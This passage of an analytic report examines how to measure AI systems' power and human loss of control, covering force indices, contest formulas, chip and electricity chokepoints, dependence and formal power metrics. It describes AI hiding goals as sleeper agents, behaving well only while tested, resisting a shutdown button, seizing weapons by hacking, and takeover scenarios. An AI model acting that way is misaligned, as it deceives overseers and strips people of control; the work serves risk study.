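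Both problems would be worse if the holder were an AI system. Three of the six components count people, so an AI system that controlled all the world's military spending, energy and steel, but had no soldiers or population, would score only 0.5. Ignoring upkeep would also understate an AI system's power. Suppose people command 100 units of resources and need 90 of them to feed, house and police themselves, while AI systems command 20 units and need 5 for electricity and repairs. AI's share of gross resources is 20 of 120 units, or 17 per cent, but its share of the resources left for fighting is 15 of 25, or 60 per cent. People could cut their consumption in an emergency, so 60 per cent is probably too high, but the gross share is a poor guide to who would win.

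### Replacing soldiers and spending

An index for AI systems would need different components. The table suggests a substitute for each of the existing ones.

| Component for a state | Substitute for an AI holder |
|---|---|
| Military personnel | Armed drones and robots that can act without a human operator |
| Military spending | Weapons that AI systems command or could take over |
| Iron and steel production | Factories that can make and repair weapons without human workers |
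| Energy consumption | Electricity supply that people could not cut off |
| Total and urban population | Compute available to run AI systems that plan and direct operations |

A count of only the weapons assigned to AI systems today would omit those that AI could take over or help develop. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought describe how systems with strong hacking abilities might seize autonomous weapons that a military has already deployed. They also expect advanced AI to speed up weapons development, without needing human workers who might alert the public.

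The amount of coercive capacity that AI systems hold depends on the attribution rule. They hold no weapons under the ownership rule, the weapons they aim and fire under the practice rule, and the weapons that people could not disarm or take back under the override rule. The override version is the hardest to estimate. Governments publish budgets and troop numbers, but they have good reasons to hide which weapons can fire without an operator and how someone might disable them.

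Even a complete inventory of weapons would leave out attacks that need few of them, such as releasing an engineered disease. Whether AI systems could kill people is a separate question that depends more on their abilities than on the weapons they hold.

### From a share of force to a chance of winning

A third of the force does not necessarily give its holder a one-in-three chance of winning. Economists describe the relationship with a contest formula, which Gordon Tullock introduced for contests such as lobbying and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discussed for combat and other conflicts. If one side commits forces x and the other commits y, the first side's chance of winning is:

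p = xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

The exponent m sets how much an advantage in size matters. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, interpret it as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on luck. As m grows, luck matters less, until the larger force always wins.

| Share of force | Chance of winning, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.02% |
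| 33% | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 31% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% |

If m is 4, an AI holder whose share rises from 10 to 33 per cent still has little chance of winning. A rise from 45 to 55 per cent is less than half as large but more than doubles its chance of winning. The same increase in power share can therefore add very different amounts of danger, depending on the starting share.

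Hirshleifer offers an alternative in which the chance depends on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k plays the role of m. With k at 0.04, a side with 20 units against 40 wins 31 per cent of the time, while a side with 100 against 200 wins about 2 per cent of the time, though each has a one-third share. If this formula is right, the chance of winning depends on the total size of the forces as well as on each side's share.

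Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits an open battlefield where both sides are well informed, and the difference formula suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and tired victors. In the difference formula, even a side that commits nothing keeps some chance of winning. An AI system with copies hidden on thousands of computers, or people resisting such a system, might be in the second kind of conflict. Hwang, who compared the two formulas, notes that there is no consensus on which is more realistic, and Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate either from real wars.

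The best data on battles suggest that success depends on more than the size of the forces. In Rotte and Schmidt's analysis of battles fought since 1600, as reported by Jia and Skaperdas, better leadership raised the attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and better intelligence by 26. Adding one to the ratio of forces, for example from 2:1 to 3:1, raised that chance by about 5 points, and better technology had no clear effect. Historians rated leadership and morale after they knew who had won, which may have inflated those two results. Rotte and Schmidt still concluded that numerical superiority had remained crucial throughout the period.

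These findings are a reason to adjust forces for effectiveness before applying either formula to AI systems. Drones don't panic or desert, and an AI system that gathers intelligence and plans well might get more from each one. If an AI that held a third of the weapons used each one twice as effectively as its opponents, the two sides would be equally strong and the AI would win half the time, whatever the value of m. Analysts usually don't know m or the relative effectiveness, so they should report a range of chances of winning for each share of weapons.

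### Obedience as a check on force

The contest formula assumes that all the forces fight, but in a coup most of them usually don't. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Suppose 5 of an army's 100 battalions rebel and m is 4. If all of the other 95 fight back, the rebels' chance of winning is less than one in 100,000. If only 3 fight back and the rest stay out, it is 89 per cent.

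Soldiers' choices can also defeat a coup or a crackdown. Officers can warn the government, conscripts can go home, and a unit can refuse to fire on a crowd. Forethought argues that AI systems loyal to one person would take those choices away, including from the supporters who first helped that person gain power.

The national capability index wouldn't reflect this, so it makes sense to measure it directly, by the minimum number of people whose cooperation someone would need to use a given force. Suppose clearing the streets of a capital takes 8,000 willing soldiers, or 32 willing operators if drones are used. The force might be the same, but 8,000 soldiers would almost certainly include some with friends in the crowd, while a ruler could probably find 32 fanatics in any large country. If the drones need no operators, the ruler can use them without anyone else's cooperation.

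Automated forces won't necessarily obey every order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect developers to face pressure to make military systems follow the law and not only their commanders' orders. In one of their scenarios, a government threatened by a rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for what to do when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

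A clear rule that robots must put the law above orders would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide, but it would also give AI systems a veto over the use of force, which is itself a little coercive capacity. This seems less dangerous than the concentration of power that fully obedient robots make more likely, as long as the robots can only refuse, because a system that can withhold force but not start using it can't seize anything. An analyst should therefore count the force that AI systems could withhold separately from the force they could use on their own initiative.

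### Military AI in 2026

AI systems already help to choose targets, and people generally still approve the strikes. The best-known system is Maven, an intelligence platform from the US company Palantir. Its role in the air strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is disputed. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September.

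Pentagon investigators blamed the attack on an Iranian primary school on faulty intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI, according to US media reports summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The school's site had once been a military facility, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a system not linked to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

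EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the Pentagon had still not published the findings of an investigation it began in March. Even if Petraeus is right, planted errors and the other tests of human approval would show more about Maven's influence than knowing who gave the order.

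Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may well prevent some mistakes, but it also means staff will rely on AI both to suggest targets and to check them.

Weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves are rarer. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that combatants have deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently in a few cases, but not yet widely. By that evidence, AI's share of force is close to zero if an analyst counts only weapons that can fire without human approval. It would be much higher in any military where AI systems propose most of the targets, but no public figures show how much higher.

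AI's share of coercive capacity could grow quickly. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together US military drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

International rules are unlikely to limit this growth soon. At UN talks in Geneva in November, about 100 countries supported legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks require consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The governments agreed only to two more years of talks and left open whether the rules would be binding.

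### Why a shift in force may appear late

AI systems that fire weapons on people's orders have no coercive power over those people until the systems stop obeying. The table follows an imaginary country as it automates its army.

| | Weapons that AI systems could fire unaided | Fewest people needed to use the army | Force that AI systems hold against people's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | 50,000 | 0% |
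| Year 6 | 30% | 6,000 | 0% |
| Year 10 | 60% | 200 | 0% |
| The day after the systems stop obeying | 60% | 0 | 60% |

The last column shows the measure that matters most to forecasters of AI takeover, and it stays at zero for ten years. Testing the weapons might not reveal the problem sooner. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that military robots could have secret loyalties, pass security tests and act on those loyalties only after deployment. They cite demonstrations in which researchers built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Their main concern is loyalty to a human plotter, but a system with goals of its own could hide them in the same way.

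The first two columns change years earlier, so they are more useful as warnings, but they also produce false alarms. For example, a ship's defences may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react, even though the crew can still switch them off. The first two columns' value as a warning also depends on how a takeover happens. If AI systems hacked into weapons that human operators normally control, or secretly built new ones, all three columns might show no danger until the day of the takeover.

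In a gradual disempowerment, human soldiers could keep their weapons and go on obeying lawful orders from ministries where AI systems had come to make the decisions. An analyst who counted weapons, or the people needed to use them, would miss this shift because nobody would have had any reason to rebel or to fire.

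## Measuring power by control of chokepoints

The engineers who run a country's electricity grid could stop most of its data centres without owning any chips or using force, because they control a chokepoint. How much power a chokepoint gives depends on how much would stop without it and how long a substitute would take to arrange. A flour mill has little power over a bakery if another mill can deliver the next day, even though the bakery can't operate without flour. A sculptor also has little power over a bank that might wait two years for a replacement lobby statue, because the bank can keep operating in the meantime.

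### Why cost is a poor guide

An obvious way to estimate how much depends on an input is to look at what buyers spend on it. A standard model from economics, the constant-elasticity production function, shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose output Y depends on one input, X, and on everything else, Z:

Y = (0.02 × Xʳ + 0.98 × Zʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

The elasticity measures how readily producers can substitute Z for X. X, Z and Y all start at 1. At those values, X accounts for 2 per cent of costs in a competitive market, whatever the elasticity.

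If substitution is easy, with an elasticity of 2, then r is 0.5, and withdrawing X completely reduces output by about 4 per cent (0.98² ≈ 0.96 of its former level). If substitution is hard, with an elasticity of 0.5, then r is −1, and cutting X to 1 per cent of its former level reduces output by about two thirds (1 ÷ (0.02 × 100 + 0.98) ≈ 0.34).

| Amount of X remaining | Output lost, elasticity 2 | Output lost, elasticity 0.5 |
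|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 3% | 15% |
| 1% | 4% | 66% |
| None | 4% | 100% |

The first row shows why an ordinary shortage is a poor test of dependence. Losing half of the input does little damage in either case, so a firm that got through a shortage easily might still collapse if the supply stopped. The input's share of costs would eventually reveal the dependence, but too late to be a useful warning. With an elasticity of 0.5, that share rises from 2 to 67 per cent once only a hundredth of the input is left.

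### Hubs that states can use

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how states turn chokepoints in global networks into power. Banks, for example, send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. It became more useful to each bank as others joined, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A government with authority over a hub like this can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else.

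To control a chokepoint, a government needs a hub on its territory and the laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to monitor other countries and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States could collect a great deal of foreign traffic, but it had no institutions for making its technology companies cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers that no single point controls the trade.

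Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. When the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government apparently began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

### The human hold over AI

AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity, repairs and permission to operate. Chip making has the best data, though its measured concentration depends on which chips are counted. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* put the Taiwanese company TSMC at 75 per cent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs, with Samsung at 6 per cent and China's SMIC at 5. For the most advanced chips used in AI, TSMC's share is over 90 per cent, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026).

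Taiwan looks less dominant in the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which counts factories by location, regardless of who owns them. In September 2025, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month for advanced logic chips, against 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Factories planned or under construction would bring Taiwan to 2.02 million and the United States to 1.46 million. But the OECD's category includes chips several generations behind the best, so the 90 per cent figure is more relevant to AI.

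None of these shares measures how long replacing a supplier would take. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market before TSMC. But these rivals would also need enough factories, and Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung still has to raise the proportion of usable chips it gets from its newest process. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that demand from AI companies kept TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre production lines fully booked, so TSMC has little spare capacity either. Since new factories take years to build, replacing most of TSMC's output would probably take years.

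TSMC itself depends on a chokepoint, the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Factories need these machines to make chips of 5 nanometres or smaller, and Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier. At the time, China's only lithography specialist could equip factories to make chips no smaller than 90 nanometres. An analyst could therefore attribute the same control over AI to ASML, TSMC, or any government that can give either company orders.

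Suppliers can also use a chokepoint without cutting anyone off. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in its October earnings call. This power helps TSMC negotiate with customers, but it can't be used to stop an AI system that is already running, because existing chips would keep working for years even if TSMC closed tomorrow. Cutting off the system's electricity would be faster, but someone would have to be willing to do it.

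### The access directive of June 2026

A government can also control AI through the companies that provide it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its most powerful model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

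The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

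The ban was short. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and a significant amount of compute for testing and research. Some of these commitments extended work already under way, so the ban may not have produced all of them. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

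Both of Farrell and Newman's conditions held, since Anthropic is an American company and export-control law let the government give it orders. The case is strong evidence that a state could withdraw a leading AI model within about a day, but much weaker evidence of how far people depended on that model, since few customers can have reorganised their work around it in three days. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the shutdown caused frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

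Substitutes were available for at least some tasks. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. But it considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in general, so the partners who lost access to it had no equal replacement. A longer ban might have sent foreign customers to Chinese providers. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that, as the ban ended, a Chinese model matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks.

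### When people cannot do without AI

An AI system can become a chokepoint for people, just as electricity is one for AI. Stead and Hobbs write that this dependence can arise either because AI becomes essential to how a society functions or because the alternatives disappear. They warn that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments and industries.

A hypothetical hospital uses AI to schedule operations, read scans and order medicines. (The figures in this and the later worked examples are invented.) In the first year, losing the system would cut the number of patients treated by 5 per cent for two days, while staff went back to telephones and paper. Eight years later, the hospital has no schedulers and hardly any radiologists, and losing the system would cut the number of patients treated by 70 per cent for six months. Spending on AI could be 1 per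 cent of the hospital's budget in both years.

Dependence is also worse for a whole country than for one organisation. A bank whose AI provider fails might switch to a rival within a week, but if every bank had to switch at once, the rival might not have enough chips to serve them all. Banks that buy from different software companies may also be relying on the same model without knowing it.

Forecasters seem to expect essential services to rely on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. These forecasts are about accidents and attacks rather than anyone withholding AI, so they are only indirect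 evidence of dependence.

The power this dependence creates doesn't automatically belong to AI. In June, the US government and Anthropic decided whether the models would run. An AI system would hold the chokepoint only if it could refuse to work and people could neither compel nor replace it.

Chokepoints can't be converted into shares of a total, because people and machines can each be indispensable. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses farming to make this point in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. If people couldn't do farm work, output would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors can't run a farm without them. If farmers lost their machines, she thinks yields would fall by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent, so an analyst should report them separately.

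Cotra uses the same two losses to define three milestones for any industry:

- Adequacy is when machines can first produce something without people, however slowly.
- Parity is when losing the AI systems would start to slow progress more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only gets in the computer's way.

She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, but that people will struggle to notice when it gets there, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

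### AI that could maintain itself

Humans would lose this hold if AI systems could maintain their own electricity supply, chip production and repairs without human labour. In another Planned Obsolescence post, from January 2026, Cotra calls this a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more of everything. AI systems clever enough to direct this work would still depend on humans until the robots and automated factories existed.

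Until then, people could in principle stop AI by refusing to work. Afterwards, refusing to work would achieve nothing, though people might still be able to bomb a data centre.

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will become self-sufficient within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. In their published debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee's main reason is that robots have poor hands and need frequent repair. He once visited a company whose pavement delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't. He also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind,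 because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads.

Cotra replies that robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, and that companies will train AI on factory workers' skills because chips are so profitable. AI systems might work out the rest by trial and error. The profit motive makes chip factories a better candidate for automation than lunch delivery. This argument is less persuasive for the thousands of minor suppliers that a chip factory also needs, and Cotra relies on general-purpose robots to cover those.

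Cotra and Lee also discuss a weaker milestone, based on how many people AI systems would still need. Cotra suggests the number might fall to thousands, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI tells them. Lee thinks it could be tens of millions, because someone has to be physically present at each mine and telephone pole. He expects AI to be capable of running a society this way at least a decade before robots can replace the people.

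Those workers would have power over AI only if they could strike together. If AI systems also ran their food supply and their police, a strike might last only a few days. Cotra accepts that AI systems could control the world while still needing people for physical work, so treating AI self-sufficiency as the point of no return would set the threshold dangerously late.

### Multiplying the loss by the time to replace

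A simple measure combines the two properties of a chokepoint:

Strength = share of output lost on withdrawal × time to replace

The result is in months of lost output. For new chips, the example below uses the average loss over four years, because existing chips would keep working at first.

| What is withdrawn | Who loses output | Loss | Time to replace | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for data centres | AI systems | 90% | 2 months | 1.8 months |
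| New advanced chips | AI systems | 25% | 48 months | 12 months |
| One of several AI models | Hospitals | 10% | Half a month | 0.05 months |
| All AI models | Hospitals | 60% | 12 months | 7.2 months |

Multiplying the loss by the time hides how fast the damage arrives. If people stopped making chips on the same day that AI systems stopped running hospitals, the hospitals would be in trouble first, although the chip chokepoint has the higher score. It makes sense to report the loss and the time alongside the product.

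A bigger weakness is that nobody knows all the substitutes in advance. Anthropic tested what other models could do with the reported vulnerabilities only after the government had acted. Backup systems can also work worse than expected, and short trials may not show it. Accidents sometimes provide a better test. Farrell and Newman recount that in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables near the Egyptian coast, and much of the Middle East and South Asia lost internet access.

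The measure also ignores how much carrying out a threat would harm whoever made it. Taiwan could do enormous damage by halting chip exports, but its own prosperity depends on them. Suppose that switching off every data centre today would reduce a country's output by 2 per cent for a month, while doing so in a decade would reduce it by 40 per cent for a year. The electricity chokepoint would score 1.8 months at both dates, but a government might be willing to use it only today. An AI system that didn't care about patients or depositors would have no such reason to hold back, unless it still needed people to keep its chips running.

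## Testing which measures track loss of human control

People may still be in charge of a hospital that cannot manage without AI. Economic output, compute and automated weapons can likewise grow without anyone losing control, and people can lose control while some of these measures barely move. A good measure of AI power should pass five tests:

- It changes when human control changes.
- It stays still when human control does not change.
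- It gives warning while people can still act.
- Analysts can observe it.
- Companies, governments and AI systems would find it hard to manipulate.

A measure that does better on one of these tests can do worse on another. A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms. Legal ownership is easy to observe but fails the first test, while people's ability to override AI systems is close to control but hard to observe.

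A claim about control also has to specify who controls what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, a city council may not understand how its AI system times the traffic lights but still be able to close a road to cars.

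Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without AI gaining it. Suppose AI-written objections flood a planning office until it can no longer approve or refuse anything. The town loses control over what gets built, but no AI system makes the decision instead, so every measure of AI's share of power would miss the loss.

The effects of AI on people are easier to observe than human control. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could study only single chat transcripts, so they measured outcomes, such as whether someone acted against their own values, rather than what the person could still do. Human control is a capacity, so every transcript could show good outcomes even if society were unable to change course.

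Warning is difficult because people may lose control gradually. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that people might not detect subtle decreases in control until they have already ceded authority. Oberman's model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows how this could happen with an AI adviser that can only send messages. If each message that encourages dependence closes a tenth of the gap between a person's present reliance and complete reliance, someone who at first follows none of the advice will follow 10 per cent of it after one message, 19 per cent after two and 88 per cent after twenty.

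An inspector who checked on the first day would find no influence. Checking each message wouldn't help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person already planned to do. In one version of the model, an adviser that seeks approval gains from building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. The model is deliberately oversimplified, so the exact numbers mean little, but the result suggests that a short trial could miss what happens over a longer relationship.

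People have a reason to manipulate any measure that has consequences. A company could pay an employee to click "approve" on every AI purchase, which would reduce its recorded unsupervised spending to zero. A military could put an operator in front of each drone, ordered to confirm every shot. The results of tests that plant errors or switch the AI off for a week are harder to fake than a record of approvals, although an AI system that recognised the test could behave well until it ended.

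### POWER and the value of having options

Some researchers have tried to measure control itself. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They wrote about AI agents, but the definition also works for people. Their measure, POWER, represents a goal as a reward for each state the world could be in:

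POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible for that goal. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

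Suppose a person starts in room A of a building, and each room is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to them, with all amounts equally likely. The table compares three versions of this situation, adapted from an example by Turner and colleagues.

| What the person can do | POWER |
|---|---|
| Only stay in room A | 0.50 |
| Stay in A, or visit room B and return to A the next day | 0.59 |
| Stay in A, or move to B and stay there | 0.67 |

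A single room is worth 0.50 on average, and the better of two rooms is worth 0.67. The middle figure, which assumes that γ is 0.9, is lower than 0.67 because someone who prefers B still has to spend every other day in A.

Turner and colleagues used POWER to prove that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems are too weak to support the usual argument for AI risk. This dispute is about what AI systems would try to do, so even if Thorstad is right, POWER could still be a good measure of what people can do.

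Another weakness of POWER is that it depends on which goals go into the average, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If the only goal were to be in room A, a prisoner locked in that room would have the highest possible POWER.

Oberman objects that POWER also confuses control with luck. Suppose the prisoner's room is so luxurious that it is worth between 0.9 and 1 whatever the prisoner's goal. The prisoner's POWER is then 0.95, well above the 0.67 of the person who can choose between two ordinary rooms. People living in comfort under AI rulers could therefore score higher than free people who have less. This is a serious flaw in a test for takeover, since some takeover scenarios leave people rich.

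Some comparisons of power may have no answer. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere, each of whom has advantages the other lacks. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a related result, that no suitable definition of power can rank all of an agent's options without information about its goals. He finds this matters less where an agent could gain nearly absolute power. By the same reasoning, analysts may be unable to agree which of two half-automated societies leaves people with more power, but they should have little trouble ranking a society in which people can do almost nothing.

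### Human power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could achieve, and give more weight to those they could achieve reliably:

W = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Each p is the probability that the person would achieve one of k possible goals if they pursued it. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, so someone who is certain to achieve whichever goal they choose has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring the probabilities penalises uncertainty. Suppose a town will get a library, a park, a road or a school.

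| What residents can do | Probability for each goal | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Get whichever one they choose | 1 | 2 bits |
| Get the one they choose half the time | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Nothing, because a lottery decides | 0.25 | −2 bits |

The measure ranks these cases correctly, but it assigns residents with no influence over a predictable ruler the same score as residents who get their way half the time. If an AI system always builds the road, whatever residents want, the probability is 1 for the road and 0 for everything else, which also gives 0 bits.

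These probabilities depend on what AI systems do. Heitzig and Potham use the AI's actual policy, so a helpful AI system increases human power. Oberman instead measures what a person could guarantee, by finding the plan that works best against the worst messages the AI could send:

Guaranteed value = max over the person's plans of [min over the AI's messages of the value to the person]

Suppose someone follows an AI's advice 60 per cent of the time, and the advice always matches what they would have done anyway. They get everything they want, which scores 1 per round, but they can guarantee only 0.4, because a hostile adviser could spoil the rounds in which they follow its advice. As Oberman puts it, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". The gap of 0.6 seems worth reporting because it shows how much people's success depends on the AI staying kind.

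Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a human and the square the human wanted to reach. They trained a robot to increase the human's power without telling it which square that was. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The measure rose most when the human gained access to squares they couldn't reach before, as a good measure of control should.

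That grid had only one human. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated grids with an AI assistant, the user it was helping and a bystander. The assistant could move boxes, and it learned to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions affect where they end up. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of grids, depending on the conditions. A study that measured only the power of AI users would have missed the bystander's loss.

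To combine the power of many people, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that gives the most weight to those who have least. In its simplest form, with I for each person's power in bits, it is:

P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + … + 2^(−Iₙ))

A group of ten people with 3 bits each scores −0.3. If one of them had all 30 bits and the other nine had none, the total would be the same but the score would fall to −3.2. The formula can therefore detect rule by a few people, which AI's share of power cannot. But the score also falls as the population grows. A group of a hundred people with 3 bits each scores −3.6, which is lower than the group of ten where one person has all the bits, so comparisons between countries would need a correction for population.

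Heitzig and Potham designed these measures as objectives for AI systems, and their analysis shows how a measure can become misleading when an AI optimises it. A robot that maximised human power would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because a destroyed robot couldn't help anyone. People would score higher without the button even though they had lost a way to override the AI. The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped people achieve their goals.

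### Why nobody can calculate this for a society

To use these formulas, an analyst needs a list of every possible state of the world, the probability that each combination of actions leads from one state to another, and a set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham's measures also need a model of how people behave. An analyst can supply all of this for a small grid, but a society described by just 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham leave methods for estimating power in larger settings to later work.

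Better approximations might solve the problem of size. A harder problem is that the calculation requires knowing how AI systems would respond if people tried to take back control, which is much of what takeover forecasters are trying to find out. An analyst who assumes the systems would obey will calculate that people have plenty of power, while one who assumes they would resist may find that people have hardly any. Using Oberman's worst case avoids this guess, but the analyst still has to estimate how much damage the systems could do in that case.

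For now, the formal measures are more useful for judging proxies than for replacing them. Judging a proxy this way would mean checking how many different outcomes people could bring about, how reliably they could do so, and how much of that ability would remain if AI systems stopped helping.

### Greenblatt's takeover scenarios

Analysts can also test a proxy on imagined cases. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described several takeovers that a forecast based on human extinction or economic collapse would miss. In one, AI systems seize power violently and kill at least hundreds of millions of people, but many survive and the economy grows rapidly. People might get only a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, which could still be enough to support an enormous population.

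Two of Greenblatt's other scenarios involve less violence. AI systems might gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and end up controlling that country too. Or they might negotiate legal rights, respect the clearest kinds of property and earn most of the world's wealth through their own work. GDP could grow throughout, and nobody would have to die. He accepts that people might disagree about how bad these two outcomes are, since everyone alive today might live well.

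He suggested testing instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. As with Oberman's guarantee, the answer doesn't depend on whether the AI systems are kind. It is also much closer to what people fear about a takeover than GDP is.

But the test would give some wrong answers on its own. An AI system that could release an engineered disease might be able to kill millions of people without governing anyone. AI systems might also govern a country by persuasion while human soldiers, who would refuse to carry out a massacre, kept all the weapons. People would have lost control of their government, but the AI systems couldn't easily kill them. Greenblatt applied the test only to AI systems that are already in control, so an analyst would still need another way to tell whether they are.

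### Running the measures against six cases

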